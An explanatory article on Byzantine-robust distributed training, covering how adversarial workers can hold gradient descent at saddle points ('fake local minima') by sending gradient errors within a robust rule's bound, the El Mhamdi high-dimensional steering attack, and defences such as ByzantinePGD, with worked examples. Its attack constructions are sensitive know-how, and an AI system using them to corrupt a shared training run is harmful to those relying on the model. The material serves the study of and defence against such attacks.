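# Escaping saddle points and fake local minima when some workers in distributed training are adversarial

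## What is being trained, who may lie, and what counts as a true local minimum?

Distributed training fits one machine-learning model on many computers at once. A central machine, the server, keeps the model's parameters, while the other machines, the workers, hold the data and compute how the parameters should change. Engineers train this way when the data or the computation is too large for a single machine. In federated learning, where the workers are people's own phones and computers, they also do it to keep the data private. Any such system has to cope with workers that crash, garble their messages or come under an attacker's control. A worker that may send anything, for whatever reason, is called Byzantine, after a problem about treacherous generals that Leslie Lamport and colleagues posed in 1982.

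How much harm Byzantine workers can do depends on the shape of the loss, the function that training minimizes. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, and its only flat place is the bottom. The losses of neural networks are not convex, and they also have saddle points, which are flat places from which the loss still falls in some direction. A method that uses only the slope cannot tell a saddle point from a minimum. Since 2018, researchers have studied whether Byzantine workers can use this to hold training at a saddle point, and what the server can do about it.

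### One round of training

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, set the problem up as follows. There are $m$ workers, and each stores $n$ data points, all independent samples from one unknown distribution. The model has $d$ parameters, which form a vector $w$. Write $f(w;z)$ for the loss of the model on a data point $z$. Worker $i$ can compute its local loss $F_i(w)$, the average of $f$ over its own $n$ points. The target of training is the population loss $F(w)=\mathbb{E}_z f(w;z)$, the expected loss on fresh data, which no machine can compute exactly. Each round has four steps:

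1. The server sends the current $w$ to every worker.
2. Each honest worker computes the gradient $\nabla F_i(w)$, the vector of partial derivatives of its local loss, and sends it back. A Byzantine worker sends any vector it likes.
3. The server combines the $m$ vectors into a single estimate $\hat g(w)$.
4. The server steps against that estimate, $w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\hat g(w)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

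A fraction $\alpha<1/2$ of the workers is Byzantine, and the server, which is honest, does not know which ones. A single adversary may control them all. It may know the algorithm and the data on every machine, including the honest ones, and may change its messages each round in response to what everyone else has sent. It cannot, however, predict the random numbers the server draws. The model is deliberately pessimistic so that a guarantee against this adversary also covers crashes, hardware faults and less sophisticated attacks.

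The server cannot simply average the workers' gradients, because one adversarial worker can set the average to any value. Suppose the model has one parameter and three workers, two of which are honest and send 2 and 3. To make the average −10, the third worker sends −35, since $(2+3-35)/3=-10$. The median of these three numbers is 2, and it stays between 2 and 3 whatever the third worker sends. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves the general result for averaging, which is that if the server uses any fixed weighted sum with non-zero weights, one Byzantine worker can make the result any vector.

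Robust aggregation rules, like the median, limit how far a minority of workers can move the result. Picking the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others withstands one Byzantine worker, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that it fails against two who collude. One sends an extreme vector that shifts the centre of the whole group, and the other sends a vector at the shifted centre, which the rule then selects. Even a good rule leaves the adversary some influence. In the example, the honest average was 2.5, and the third worker could still set the result anywhere between 2 and 3. Adversarial messages of moderate size are hard to detect, and Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) warn in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that they can still reduce performance significantly.

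### Flat places, good and bad

The picture to keep in mind is a loss with a single parameter,

$$F(w)=\tfrac14(w^2-1)^2 .$$

Its graph has two valleys with a hump between them. The loss is 0 at the bottoms of the valleys, $w=-1$ and $w=1$, and 1/4 at the top of the hump, $w=0$. The gradient, $w^3-w$, is zero at all three points. The second derivative, $3w^2-1$, distinguishes the bottoms, where it equals 2, from the top, where it equals −1.

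With $d$ parameters, the Hessian $\nabla^2F(w)$, the matrix of all second derivatives, takes the place of the single second derivative. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along $d$ perpendicular directions. If the smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, is negative, the loss curves downwards along the matching eigenvector. A saddle in the everyday sense curves up in one direction and down in another, like a mountain pass. Adding a second parameter $v$ and a term $v^2/2$ to the double well turns the top of the hump into such a saddle, with curvatures −1 and 1. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) uses "saddle point" to include local maxima too, since an optimizer should escape both, and the Byzantine literature follows this usage.

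Two constants limit how quickly the landscape can change. The gradient is $L$-Lipschitz if $\|\nabla F(w)-\nabla F(w')\|\le L\|w-w'\|$ for all $w$ and $w'$, and the Hessian is $\rho$-Lipschitz if $\|\nabla^2F(w)-\nabla^2F(w')\|\le\rho\|w-w'\|$. Since $L$ caps the curvature, it determines how long a step is safe, and a common choice is $\eta=1/L$. The constant $\rho$ determines how far one can move before the curvature measured at the start becomes unreliable. For the double well on the interval from −2 to 2, $L=11$ and $\rho=12$. Neither constant exists over the whole line, as is the case for many ordinary losses. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (2025) relaxes the requirement, with constants that depend on the loss at the starting point.

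No algorithm finds an exact minimum in finite time, so the working target has two tolerances. A point $w$ is an $(\varepsilon_g,\varepsilon_H)$-second-order stationary point if

$$\|\nabla F(w)\|\le\varepsilon_g\quad\text{and}\quad\lambda_{\min}(\nabla^2F(w))\ge-\varepsilon_H .$$

With $\varepsilon_g=0.1$ and $\varepsilon_H=0.5$ on the double well, the gradient test alone accepts three short intervals, around −1, 0 and 1. The curvature test rejects the middle interval because the second derivative there is below −0.96, but with $\varepsilon_H=1$ it would accept the top of the hump.

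Many authors use one tolerance $\varepsilon$ and set $\varepsilon_g=\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_H=\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$, a convention that goes back to Nesterov and Polyak. They use the square root because curvature weaker than $\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$ could vanish before it changed the gradient by $\varepsilon$. Over a distance of $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\rho}$, a curvature of $\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$ changes the gradient by $\varepsilon$, but the Hessian can also change by as much as $\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$.

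A point can pass both tests with zero tolerance and still not be a local minimum. For example, $w^3$ has zero gradient and zero second derivative at 0, but it decreases to the left. *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2018) notes that escaping such higher-order saddles can be NP-hard, so the theory does not require it. Instead, the theory assumes that every saddle of the loss is strict, with $\lambda_{\min}<0$, which makes exact second-order stationary points the same as local minima. Approximate ones need a quantitative version of this assumption. A loss is $(\theta,\gamma,\zeta)$-strict saddle if at every point either the gradient norm is at least $\theta$, or $\lambda_{\min}\le-\gamma$, or a local minimum lies within distance $\zeta$. Any point that passes the two tests with $\varepsilon_g<\theta$ and $\varepsilon_H<\gamma$ is then within $\zeta$ of a local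 minimum. The double well satisfies this definition with $\theta=0.1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\zeta=0.06$.

A local minimum can be worse than the global one, but some problems have no such minima. *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems* (Ge, Jin and Zheng, 2017) proves that, given enough data of the right kind, every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict in matrix sensing (recovering a low-rank matrix from linear measurements), matrix completion and robust principal component analysis. Similar theorems exist for tensor decomposition, dictionary learning and phase retrieval. The evidence for deep networks in general is much weaker. Theorems cover certain classes of network, and beyond those there are only suggestions that most local minima are about as good as the global one.

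### Leaving a saddle when every worker is honest

Suppose for now that the server receives the exact gradient. Plain gradient descent then reaches a point with gradient norm at most $\varepsilon$ in about $L(F(w_0)-F^*)/\varepsilon^2$ steps, where $w_0$ is the starting point and $F^*$ is the lowest value of the loss. The bound does not guarantee that this point is near a local minimum. For example, gradient descent started at exactly $w=0$ on the double well never moves, because the gradient there is zero.

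Gradient descent started at $w=0.001$ with $\eta=0.1$ does move away from the top. Each step multiplies $w$ by roughly 1.1, and the iterate passes 0.5 in under 70 steps. Because the growth is exponential, starting a thousand times closer to the top adds only about 70 steps. Escape can be much slower on a loss with many saddles. Gradient descent from a random start ends at a second-order stationary point with probability one, provided it converges, but *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) shows that getting there can take exponential time in the worst case.

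In 2017, Jin and colleagues analysed a remedy called perturbed gradient descent. The algorithm runs ordinary gradient descent until the gradient falls below a threshold smaller than $\varepsilon$ by a factor that grows like the square of a logarithm. It then perturbs the current point by moving to one drawn uniformly at random from a ball around it, with a radius of order $\varepsilon/L$ up to logarithms. Ordinary descent resumes for roughly $L/\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$ steps. If the loss has dropped by about $\sqrt{\varepsilon^3/\rho}$ by then, the point was a saddle and the run continues. Otherwise, the algorithm stops and returns the point from before the perturbation.

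Near a saddle the loss is almost quadratic. Each step multiplies the displacement along a direction with curvature $-\gamma$ by $1+\eta\gamma$ and shrinks displacements along upward-curving directions, so a kick can fail only if it has almost no component along the downward direction. The kicks that fail form a thin, warped band through the ball. The proof bounds the band's thickness by showing that if two points in the ball differ only along the downward direction, and by more than a small fraction of $1/\sqrt d$ times the radius, descent cannot get stuck from both. A random kick therefore misses the band with high probability.

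The random kick also avoids another obstacle. *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos, 2026) illustrates it on the same double well, up to a constant factor. Any rule that steps downhill must step left from points left of the top and right from points right of the top. If the rule is also continuous, its step at the top must be zero.

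Escaping turns out to cost almost nothing extra. A successful escape lowers the loss by about $\sqrt{\varepsilon^3/\rho}$ in about $L/\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$ steps, which comes to $\varepsilon^2/L$ per step, the same rate as ordinary descent with a gradient of norm $\varepsilon$. The total is therefore still of order

$$\frac{L\,(F(w_0)-F^*)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

times the fourth power of a logarithm, and the dimension $d$ enters only through that logarithm. The result is an $(\varepsilon,\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon})$-second-order stationary point with any chosen probability short of one. With noisy gradients from random batches of data the price is higher: *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) gives about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ iterations, when those noisy gradients are themselves Lipschitz.

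Spreading the computation over a network complicates the analysis even when every machine is honest. *Convergence Analysis of Noisy Distributed Gradient Descent for Non-convex Optimization* (Qin, Cantoni and Pu, 2025) studies this case with no server. Each machine keeps its own copy of the parameters, averages it with its neighbours' copies, and takes a gradient step with its own random noise. The noise that pushes the copies off a saddle also pushes them apart, so the proof has to control both effects. With a small enough step size $\eta$, and under extra assumptions about the loss near its minima, every machine ends with high probability within a distance of order $\sqrt\eta$ of a local minimum. The number of iterations this takes grows like $\eta^{-4}$ times a factor that depends on the confidence required.

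### When the gradient is wrong by up to Δ

With Byzantine workers the server no longer has $\nabla F(w)$. It has the output of a robust aggregation rule, which is off by some amount. Yin and colleagues (2019) capture this with one definition. A source of gradients is a $\Delta$-inexact gradient oracle if, for every $w$,

$$\|\hat g(w)-\nabla F(w)\|\le\Delta .$$

The error may be any vector of length up to $\Delta$, and the adversary may choose it after seeing all the data and all earlier rounds. Random noise tends to cancel over many steps, but this error can point in the same harmful direction every time.

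The definition separates an optimisation problem from a statistical one. The optimisation problem is to determine how good a point an algorithm can reach, and how fast, for a given $\Delta$. The statistical problem is to determine how small a $\Delta$ the server can achieve for given $m$, $n$, $d$ and $\alpha$. Someone who invents a better aggregation rule only has to work out its $\Delta$ to apply the optimisation theorem unchanged. Much of the statistical difficulty comes from the requirement that the error bound hold "for every $w$". Workers reuse the same $n$ data points in every round and the adversary adapts to them, so the bound must hold simultaneously over the whole region through which the parameters might travel, not just at one fixed $w$.

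For a single step the effect of the error is easy to calculate. With $\eta=1/L$, the new point $w'$ satisfies

$$F(w')\le F(w)-\frac{\|\nabla F(w)\|^2-\Delta^2}{2L}.$$

As long as the norm of the true gradient is larger than $\Delta$, the loss decreases whatever the adversary does, but below $\Delta$ the inequality no longer guarantees a decrease. Robust gradient descent can therefore reduce the gradient norm to about $\Delta$, and the early Byzantine-robust methods had guarantees of this kind for non-convex losses.

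In March 2017, the same month that Jin and colleagues released their theorem on perturbed gradient descent, Blanchard and colleagues called it "generally hopeless" to aim for a proof of convergence to a local minimum on a non-convex loss, even on a single machine. They proved instead that their rule, Krum, which selects the vector closest to its nearest neighbours, brings the parameters to a region where the loss is "almost flat". Yin and colleagues (2018) obtained small gradients with the median and the trimmed mean, and Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, proved convergence to critical points, which are points of zero gradient. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) still defines the task as computing a critical point despite the Byzantine workers. Work on the aggregation rules also continues, and Bareilles, Bouaziz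 and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that MultiKrum, a popular extension of Krum, is robust. A more accurate rule makes $\Delta$ smaller, but a guarantee about the gradient alone is still satisfied at the top of the hump in the double well, where the true gradient is exactly zero.

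## How can dishonest workers make a saddle point look like a minimum?

Gradient descent that starts exactly at the top of the double well's hump never moves. With honest workers this hardly matters, because even a tiny displacement grows until the iterate reaches a valley. Byzantine workers can stop the displacement from growing. Yin and colleagues call it a saddle-point attack when these workers coordinate their messages to steer training into a saddle point. Their two small examples compare the damage on a convex and a non-convex loss, and the same saddle with and without an adversary.

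### Stuck on top of the hump

The double well $F(w)=\tfrac14(w^2-1)^2$ has gradient $w^3-w$. Suppose that the server's estimate of it may be off by up to $\Delta$, where $\Delta\le 1/2$. Whenever $|w|\le\Delta$,

$$|w^3-w|=|w|\,(1-w^2)\le|w|\le\Delta ,$$

so zero is a permitted estimate. The adversary arranges for the server to compute exactly zero, the server takes a step of length zero, and the next round goes the same way. The iterate stays where it is forever. Its loss is at least $F(1/2)=9/64$, while the loss at the bottom of either valley is 0. If the starting point is uniform on the interval from $-r$ to $r$, this strategy works with probability $\Delta/r$, or with certainty when $r\le\Delta$.

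The same trick does little damage on the convex loss $(w-1)^2$. The gradient, $2(w-1)$, is smaller than $\Delta$ in magnitude only within $\Delta/2$ of the minimum, and farther away every permitted estimate has the correct sign. The adversary can therefore hold the iterate only where the loss is at most $\Delta^2/4$. With $\Delta=0.1$ that is 0.0025, compared with about 0.245 at the edge of the trap on the double well. Reducing $\Delta$ to 0.01 lowers the convex bound a hundredfold. It also makes the trap on the double well ten times narrower, but a run that starts inside the trap ends no better than before.

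Three workers and a median are enough to produce the attack. At $w=0.05$ the true gradient is about −0.05. Each honest worker has only a finite sample of data, so suppose that one computes −0.12 and the other 0.02. The Byzantine worker sends 0, which is then the median. Its message lies between the two honest ones, so no test for outliers would pick it out. The honest workers use the same data in every round and the iterate has not moved, so they send the same numbers again and the median is again 0. (When they use small random batches instead, their messages spread out further, and the variance attack exploits that extra room.)

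Yin and colleagues let the adversary choose any vector within $\Delta$ of the true gradient, but a minority of workers may not be able to produce all of those vectors. In the example, if the honest workers had sent −0.06 and −0.04, the median would have been negative whatever the third worker sent, and the iterate would have moved off to the right. How much of the permitted error the adversary can use depends on the aggregation rule and on how much the honest messages disagree.

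### Stuck on a mountain pass

The other example has two parameters. Near the origin the loss is

$$F(w)=\tfrac12 w_1^2-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w_2^2 ,$$

which curves up along $w_1$ and down along $w_2$. (Farther out it has to turn upwards again, or it would have no minimum.) The downward curvature $\lambda$ is larger than the tolerance $\varepsilon_H$, so the origin fails the curvature test and an algorithm should not return it.

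Suppose the server perturbs the parameters to a random point in a disc of radius $r$ around the origin and then runs gradient descent. With exact gradients, each step multiplies $w_2$ by $1+\eta\lambda$, so the iterate leaves the disc unless $w_2$ starts at exactly zero, which happens with probability zero.

Now suppose the adversary can change the gradient by up to $\Delta$. The true gradient is $(w_1,-\lambda w_2)$, but the adversary makes the server compute $(w_1,0)$. This error has size $\lambda|w_2|$, which is within the limit as long as $|w_2|\le\Delta/\lambda$. Then $w_2$ stays fixed while $w_1$ shrinks to zero as it should, so the iterate converges to $(0,w_2)$. The gradient the server computes shrinks smoothly to zero, as it would if the iterate were converging to a minimum.

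The attack succeeds for every starting point in the band $|w_2|\le\Delta/\lambda$, so the probability of getting stuck is the share of the disc's area that lies in the band. Writing $q=\Delta/(\lambda r)$ for the half-width of the band relative to the radius of the disc, this comes to

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arcsin q+q\sqrt{1-q^2}\right)\quad\text{for }q<1,$$

and to 1 for $q\ge1$. The server could also use the longest kicks available and pick a random point on the circle of radius $r$ instead of inside it. Yin and colleagues note that the band still catches part of the circle, with probability $(2/\pi)\arcsin q$. For $\lambda=0.1$ and $\Delta=0.01$ the band reaches 0.1 to either side of the saddle, and the probabilities are as follows.

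| Radius $r$ | $q$ | Stuck, starting inside the disc | Stuck, starting on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The band's half-width is $\Delta/\lambda$, so gentle saddles, where $\lambda$ is small, are the easiest to exploit. With $\lambda=0.01$ the band would be ten times as wide, and even a kick of radius 1 would certainly fail.

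Outside the band, the adversary can only delay the escape. At $w_2=0.15$ the true downward slope is 0.015, and after the worst permitted change it is still 0.005. Under this attack, the distance from the edge of the band, rather than from the saddle, grows by a factor of $1+\eta\lambda$ in each step. With $\eta=1$, the iterate takes just over 30 steps to get from 0.15 to 1, compared with about 20 in an honest run.

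### The valley the server computes

The band has a simple interpretation. Take the loss above and add a V-shaped term to it:

$$G(w)=\tfrac12 w_1^2-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w_2^2+\Delta|w_2| .$$

The new term has slope $\Delta$ on one side of $w_2=0$ and $-\Delta$ on the other. The gradients of $G$ and $F$ therefore differ by exactly $\Delta$, and an adversary that can shift the gradient by that much can make the server compute the gradient of $G$ at every point where $w_2\ne0$. $G$ has a real local minimum at the origin, where $F$ has a saddle point. Along the $w_2$ direction, $G$ rises on both sides to a height of $\Delta^2/(2\lambda)$ at $|w_2|=\Delta/\lambda$, then falls. With the numbers from the table, this barrier is 0.0005 high at a distance of 0.1. Descent on $G$ from inside the barrier returns towards the saddle, and once the iterate is close, the adversary can report a gradient whose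 second coordinate is zero so that the iterate stays there.

This barrier illustrates the argument and is not a result from the paper, but it explains why Yin and colleagues use the term "fake local minima". *Escaping Saddle Points in Distributed Newton's Method* (2021) describes *Byzantine* saddle attacks in the same way and adds that the fake minima lie close to a saddle point and far from the true minima.

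On the double well, the same construction has a more drastic effect when $\Delta$ is large. The slope between the hump and a valley is never steeper than $2/(3\sqrt3)$, or about 0.385. If $\Delta$ exceeds that, $F(w)+\Delta|w|$ rises in both directions from $w=0$, and its only minimum is at the top of the hump. An adversary could then move a model that had already reached the bottom of a valley back up to the top of the hump.

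Even without an adversary, an approximation of the loss can have minima that the true loss lacks. In 2018, Jin and colleagues studied the shallow minima that appear when an average over a finite sample replaces the population loss. Their algorithm escapes these minima by averaging slope estimates from many random points around the current one, which smooths out narrow valleys. They extend the idea to a gradient field that is close to the true one everywhere. Yin and colleagues explain that smoothing does not carry over to Byzantine workers, whose errors need not come from any nearby function. The function $G$ is only one of the adversary's options. The adversary can also respond differently to the same parameters in different rounds, and if the server queries a cloud of nearby points, it can push all the estimates in the same direction, so averaging does not remove the error.

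### Why robust aggregation and a small kick are not enough

A robust aggregation rule guarantees that its gradient estimate is off by at most $\Delta$, and the attack never pushes the error past that bound. The true gradient is zero at a saddle and changes continuously, so every saddle is surrounded by a region where the gradient is shorter than $\Delta$ and the rule can return zero without breaking its guarantee. A better rule shrinks this region, and halving $\Delta$ halves its width, but no rule can remove it while the server has only finite data to estimate from.

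Random kicks are the standard way to leave a saddle, but at a gentle saddle, where $\lambda$ is much smaller than $L$, the standard kick is too short to get out of the band. In perturbed gradient descent, the kick's radius is at most of order $\varepsilon/L$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target gradient norm. The server cannot count on getting much below $\varepsilon=\Delta$, which gives a radius of about $\Delta/L$. The band has half-width $\Delta/\lambda$, and $\lambda$ is never larger than $L$. At a gentle saddle the band is much wider than the kick, so every kick lands well inside it and trying again does not help. Because the loss has not dropped by much, perturbed gradient descent then stops and returns the saddle, and it would do so even with exact loss values.

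With exact gradients, the kicks that fail to escape the saddle point lie in a band whose width is a small fraction of the kick's length, so even a tiny kick usually works. Under attack, the band's half-width is $\Delta/\lambda$ regardless of the kick's length.

The problem gets worse as the number of parameters grows. A random kick of length $r$ in $d$ dimensions typically moves the iterate by only about $r/\sqrt d$ along any one direction. If a model has a million parameters and a single direction of escape, a kick of length 1 moves the iterate about 0.001 in that direction, far inside a band that extends to 0.1. Yin and colleagues address this by using several larger kicks.

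### Why random noise of the same size is less harmful

An error of size $\Delta$ is not enough by itself to hold the iterate at a saddle. Suppose that the second coordinate of the gradient carries an error of $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ in each round, as in the example above, but that a fair coin decides the sign. Let the run start at the saddle itself, with $\lambda=0.1$ and $\eta=1$. The coordinate $w_2$ then follows

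$$w_2\leftarrow 1.1\,w_2\pm0.01 .$$

The first error moves the iterate off the saddle, and every later step multiplies the displacement by 1.1. Later errors may oppose the first one, but the displacement has grown by then, so they have less and less effect. After 40 steps the typical distance from the saddle is about 1, provided the quadratic shape extends that far. The noise helps here, because exact gradient descent from the same point would not have moved at all.

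The adversary's errors may be no larger than these random ones, but they are effective because they depend on where the iterate is. They push $w_2$ down when it is positive and up when it is negative, which errors with random signs cannot do consistently.

Several convergence theorems rely on this property of random noise. *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients* (2018) shows that, under a condition on the noise, an ordinary step of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from randomly chosen data, can replace the deliberate kick. *Second-Order Guarantees of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Optimization* (Vlaski and Sayed, 2019) assumes only a relative bound on the noise variance, rather than a fixed one, and some noise in a descent direction at every saddle.

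Noise still slows training. If the estimates are correct on average, with variance at most $\sigma^2$, the theorem in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* multiplies the number of iterations by roughly $1+\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ when the noisy gradients are Lipschitz and $\varepsilon$ is small. The server can make $\varepsilon$ arbitrarily small by running longer. Running longer does not help against an adversary, which can keep a run stuck in the band indefinitely.

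### Steering towards a bad model is a different attack

Byzantine workers can also ruin a model without using a saddle. The attack in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) exploits the large number of parameters. Many aggregation rules judge a vector by its distance from the others, and that distance can be the same whether two vectors differ slightly in every coordinate or enormously in one. If honest gradients differ by 0.01 in each of a million coordinates, they are $0.01\times\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=10$ apart. A Byzantine worker can therefore send the honest average with an error on the order of 10 in a single coordinate, and its distance from the other vectors will be no more unusual than an honest gradient's. In general this leeway grows at least like $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. The attack uses it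 to push the parameters into a region that honest training rarely reaches.

El Mhamdi and colleagues trained a model to recognize handwritten digits using 30 honest workers and 27 Byzantine ones, which ran the attack only for the first 50 rounds. Under Krum, and under a rule that picks the vector with the smallest total distance to the rest, the model had still not recovered 950 rounds later. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 18 Byzantine workers out of 39 ran the attack throughout training. Krum's accuracy fell by 33%, and the other rule produced no useful model.

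A saddle-point attack does no lasting damage. If the workers in the two-parameter example turn honest while the iterate rests at $w_2=0.05$, ordinary descent moves it to $w_2=1$ in just over 30 steps. Honest gradients, by contrast, keep the iterate at a poor but genuine minimum, so the adversary can leave once training has arrived there. The saddle-point attack doesn't need large errors, and it works even on a loss with one parameter.

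El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a different defence, Bulyan. It applies an existing rule repeatedly to select a set of vectors, then averages, in each coordinate, the selected values closest to their median. Bulyan needs at least $4\alpha m+3$ workers in total and reduces attackers' leeway in any one coordinate to the order of $1/\sqrt d$. With 9 Byzantine workers and 30 honest ones, its accuracy matched that of plain averaging with no attack. However, its convergence guarantee is only that the gradient goes to zero, and the gradient is also zero at a saddle point. An algorithm guaranteed to find a local minimum avoids this problem, but the minimum it finds may be a bad one.

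Neither poor accuracy nor a high training loss is enough to tell which of the two has happened. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) reports that its attack on federated learning makes training converge to saddle points, but it infers this from the training loss without measuring the curvature.

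## How does Byzantine perturbed gradient descent escape?

To escape a saddle point under attack, the server has to perturb the parameters enough to move them outside the region the adversary controls, then check whether the perturbation worked. Yin and colleagues presented an algorithm that does both, Byzantine perturbed gradient descent (ByzantinePGD), at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. To their knowledge, it was the first algorithm guaranteed to reach an approximate local minimizer of a non-convex loss under adversarial gradient errors.

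1. The server collects gradients at the current parameters $w$ and combines them robustly into $\hat g(w)$. While $\|\hat g(w)\|>3\Delta$, it takes ordinary steps $w\leftarrow w-\hat g(w)/L$.
2. When the norm is at most $3\Delta$, the server stores the current point as $\tilde w$ and makes up to $Q$ attempts to escape from it.
3. Each attempt starts with a fresh kick. The server draws a point $w'_0$ uniformly at random from the ball of radius $r$ around $\tilde w$.
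4. From $w'_0$ it runs at most $T_{\rm th}$ steps of descent, again with robust gradients. Before each step, and once more at the end, it measures how far the iterate has moved from $w'_0$.
5. If that distance reaches $R$, the server declares an escape and goes back to step 1 from where the iterate now is.
6. If the steps run out first, the server returns to $\tilde w$ and makes the next attempt. After $Q$ failures it stops and outputs $\tilde w$.

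The workers' job is the same as in ordinary training.

The threshold of $3\Delta$ comes from the one-step inequality for inexact gradients. If the estimate is longer than $3\Delta$, the true gradient is longer than $2\Delta$, and the step lowers the loss by at least $3\Delta^2/(2L)$. If the estimate is shorter, the true gradient is at most $4\Delta$, which is the algorithm's final accuracy. Any threshold above $2\Delta$ would work with different constants. With a threshold of exactly $2\Delta$, the true gradient might be only $\Delta$ long, and the inequality would not guarantee progress.

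### A run on the mountain pass

The two-parameter saddle, $\tfrac12w_1^2-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w_2^2$ with $\lambda=0.1$, $\Delta=0.01$ and step size 1, shows the algorithm at work. The adversary can hold any iterate with $|w_2|\le0.1$. Suppose the server uses kicks of radius $r=0.3$, allows 60 steps per attempt and counts a distance of $R=1$ as an escape. (These settings are chosen by hand for the example, and the quadratic shape has to extend far enough.)

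A kick lands in the band with probability 0.42. The adversary can delay an iterate that starts just outside the band, but the iterate runs out of steps only if it starts within about 0.003 of the edge. This raises the probability that an attempt fails from 0.42 to 0.43. Six attempts all fail with probability 0.006, and a successful attempt leaves the loss more than 0.05 below its value at the saddle.

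At a genuine minimum, the same settings make the algorithm stop. Where the loss is flat, the adversary can move the iterate by $\Delta$ per step, or 0.6 in 60 steps, and upward curvature makes this harder. The distance therefore stays below 1, every attempt reaches the step limit, and the server returns the point. Without the step limit, an adversary could move the iterate any distance across a flat region.

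### Longer kicks, and more of them

Yin and colleagues use the kick to defeat the adversary's errors as well as to leave the saddle, so its length has to depend on $\Delta$. Their choice is

$$r=4\,\Delta^{3/5}d^{3/10}\rho^{-1/2}.$$

The band's half-width, $\Delta/\lambda$, explains this formula. The theorem allows downward curvature of order $\Delta^{2/5}d^{1/5}$, so the gentlest saddles the algorithm must escape have $\lambda$ of about that size, and their bands have a half-width of order $\Delta^{3/5}d^{-1/5}$. A random kick moves about $r/\sqrt d$ along any one direction, which is of the same order, so it has a fair chance of landing outside the band. For $\Delta=10^{-6}$ and $d=L=\rho=1$, the kick's radius is about 0.001, a thousand times the $\Delta/L$ of perturbed gradient descent.

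Much longer kicks would also cause problems. A kick of length $r$ from a point with gradient norm $4\Delta$ can raise the loss by as much as $4\Delta r+Lr^2/2$, and the descent that follows has to lower the loss by more than this to make progress. The Hessian can also change by up to $\rho r$ over the kick, so the downward direction at $\tilde w$ may no longer lead downwards where the iterate lands.

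Yin and colleagues prove only that a kick of this size succeeds with probability at least one half, whereas a single kick in perturbed gradient descent can be made to fail with arbitrarily small probability. Repeating the kick reduces the chance of failure more efficiently than lengthening it. In the mountain-pass example, the chance of landing in the band falls roughly in proportion to $1/r$, so cutting it a hundredfold would take a kick about a hundred times longer, but seven kicks that each have an even chance of success would all fail with probability only $1/128$.

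The adversary cannot spoil later attempts by learning from earlier ones. The stuck region contains every starting point from which *some* adversarial strategy, including one informed by earlier attempts, would keep the iterate within distance $R$ for $T_{\rm th}$ steps. Each fresh kick misses this region with probability at least one half, regardless of earlier attempts, because the adversary cannot predict the server's random numbers.

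### Why the server measures distance

To use the loss test from the original perturbed gradient descent under attack, the server would have to collect loss values, some of which may be false, from the workers and combine them robustly. The combined estimate would also have to be very accurate. With a target gradient norm of $\varepsilon=\Delta$, the drop that Jin and colleagues test for is at most about $\sqrt{\Delta^3/\rho}$, or 0.001 when $\Delta=0.01$ and $\rho=1$. An error of 0.01 in the estimated loss would hide a drop that small.

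The server holds the parameters, so it can compute the distance travelled exactly, and no worker can falsify it.

Distance can replace loss because descent cannot move far in a few steps without making progress. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* calls this "improve or localize". For descent with exact gradients and a step size $\eta\le1/L$,

$$\|w_t-w_0\|^2\le 2\eta t\,\bigl(F(w_0)-F(w_t)\bigr).$$

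A step of length $\ell$ lowers the loss by at least $\ell^2/(2\eta)$. Covering a distance $R$ in $T$ steps requires an average step length of at least $R/T$, so together the steps lower the loss by at least $R^2/(2\eta T)$. Yin and colleagues prove a version of this that allows for gradient errors and for the loss added by the kick.

If the adversary provokes an "escape" from a point that was not a saddle, the true loss still falls, provided that $r$, $R$ and $T_{\rm th}$ are in the right proportions. The argument for this decrease doesn't use the curvature at $\tilde w$. Since the loss is bounded below, the adversary cannot provoke false escapes forever.

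The later version of perturbed gradient descent in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* also works without loss values. It adds a small random vector at every step and never checks whether it has escaped. The theorem guarantees that the run visits a second-order stationary point at least once. After twice as many iterations, half of the points visited are second-order stationary, but the algorithm does not identify which half. ByzantinePGD's distance test lets it stop and return one particular point.

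### Searching for the downward direction instead

Two other methods from 2017 use the kick to find the direction in which the loss curves downwards. Xu, Jin and Yang (2017), in *First-order Stochastic Algorithms for Escaping From Saddle Points in Almost Linear Time*, introduced Neon, short for "negative curvature originated from noise". It starts with a short random vector $u$ and repeats

$$u\leftarrow u-\eta\bigl(\nabla F(\tilde w+u)-\nabla F(\tilde w)\bigr).$$

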